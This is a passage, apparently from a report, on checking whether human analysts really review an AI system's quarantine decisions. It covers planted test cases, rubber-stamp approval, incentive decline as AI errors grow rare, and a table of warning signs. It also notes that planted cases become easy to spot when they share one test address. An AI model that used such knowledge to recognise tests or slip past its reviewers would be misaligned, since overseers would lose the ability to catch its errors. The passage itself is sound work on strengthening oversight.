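A team of three can't run tests of this size, but it can look for serious failures. If analysts catch 90% of attacks, there is only about a 1% chance that they will miss six or more out of 20. A team that misses six should therefore investigate, and can go through each miss to see whether the evidence was absent, hard to find or ignored. Finding all 20 is less informative, because that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 86%.

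Small providers could also share a set of planted cases and pool their results, or replay old cases whose outcomes are now known. Wrongful quarantines are easier to study than misses because harmless cases are plentiful, so a team can have someone recheck 200 proposed quarantines without planting any cases.

### Signs that review has become a formality

A person can approve each decision without examining it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the usual definition of a "human in the loop" is so vague that it is practically meaningless.

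Careful reviewers can look like careless ones when the AI is good. If the AI is wrong about 1% of cases, a person who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and one who catches 80% of its mistakes will be right 99.8% of the time. That difference is hard to detect without checking thousands of cases.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that rarer AI errors also weaken the incentive to check. In their model, workers choose their effort according to their pay. If pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The model describes workers who label data, and analysts on a salary may also care about their colleagues and customers. But analysts too have less to gain from careful checking when the AI is nearly always right.

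The researchers' remedy is to have the AI give deliberately wrong advice in a small share of cases and pay reviewers a bonus for catching it. The reward then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how often the AI fails naturally. A provider should plant errors only in test accounts, since false advice about a real customer could lead to a wrongful quarantine.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
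|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree with the system on nearly every case | They copy its verdicts | The system is nearly always right | Hide its verdict for a random sample |
| Decisions take a few seconds | Nobody reads the evidence | The case is familiar or clear | Log which evidence analysts open |
| Analysts miss planted cases | They don't investigate | The planted cases are too hard | Give the same cases to a careful reviewer |
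| Customers win most appeals | Approval came without real checking | Householders supplied new facts | Ask whether the analyst could have known those facts |

Near-total agreement between analysts and an automated system is hard to interpret. If the system is right 95% of the time and an analyst is independently right 90% of the time, they should agree on about 86% of cases. Agreement of 99% suggests copying, but it could also occur because both rely on the same clear honeypot reports. If agreement falls to 86% when analysts can't see the system's verdict, they are changing their answers to match it. Testing whether those changes are improvements requires cases with known answers.

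A short decision time is stronger evidence that an analyst skipped the review when it is too short for a review to be physically possible. Twenty seconds doesn't show this, because that was the usual pace in Layman and Roden's experiment. An analyst who approves a quarantine in two seconds without opening the case hasn't reviewed it, even if the quarantine turns out to be right. A slow decision doesn't prove care either, since the case may sit open while the analyst does something else.

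Missed planted cases are the most direct sign that review is failing, because the right answer is known. But planted cases show only how analysts handle the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant, and catching them is reassuring only if they look like ordinary cases. If every planted alert comes from the same test address, analysts will soon learn to recognise it and could catch them all without assessing the alerts themselves.
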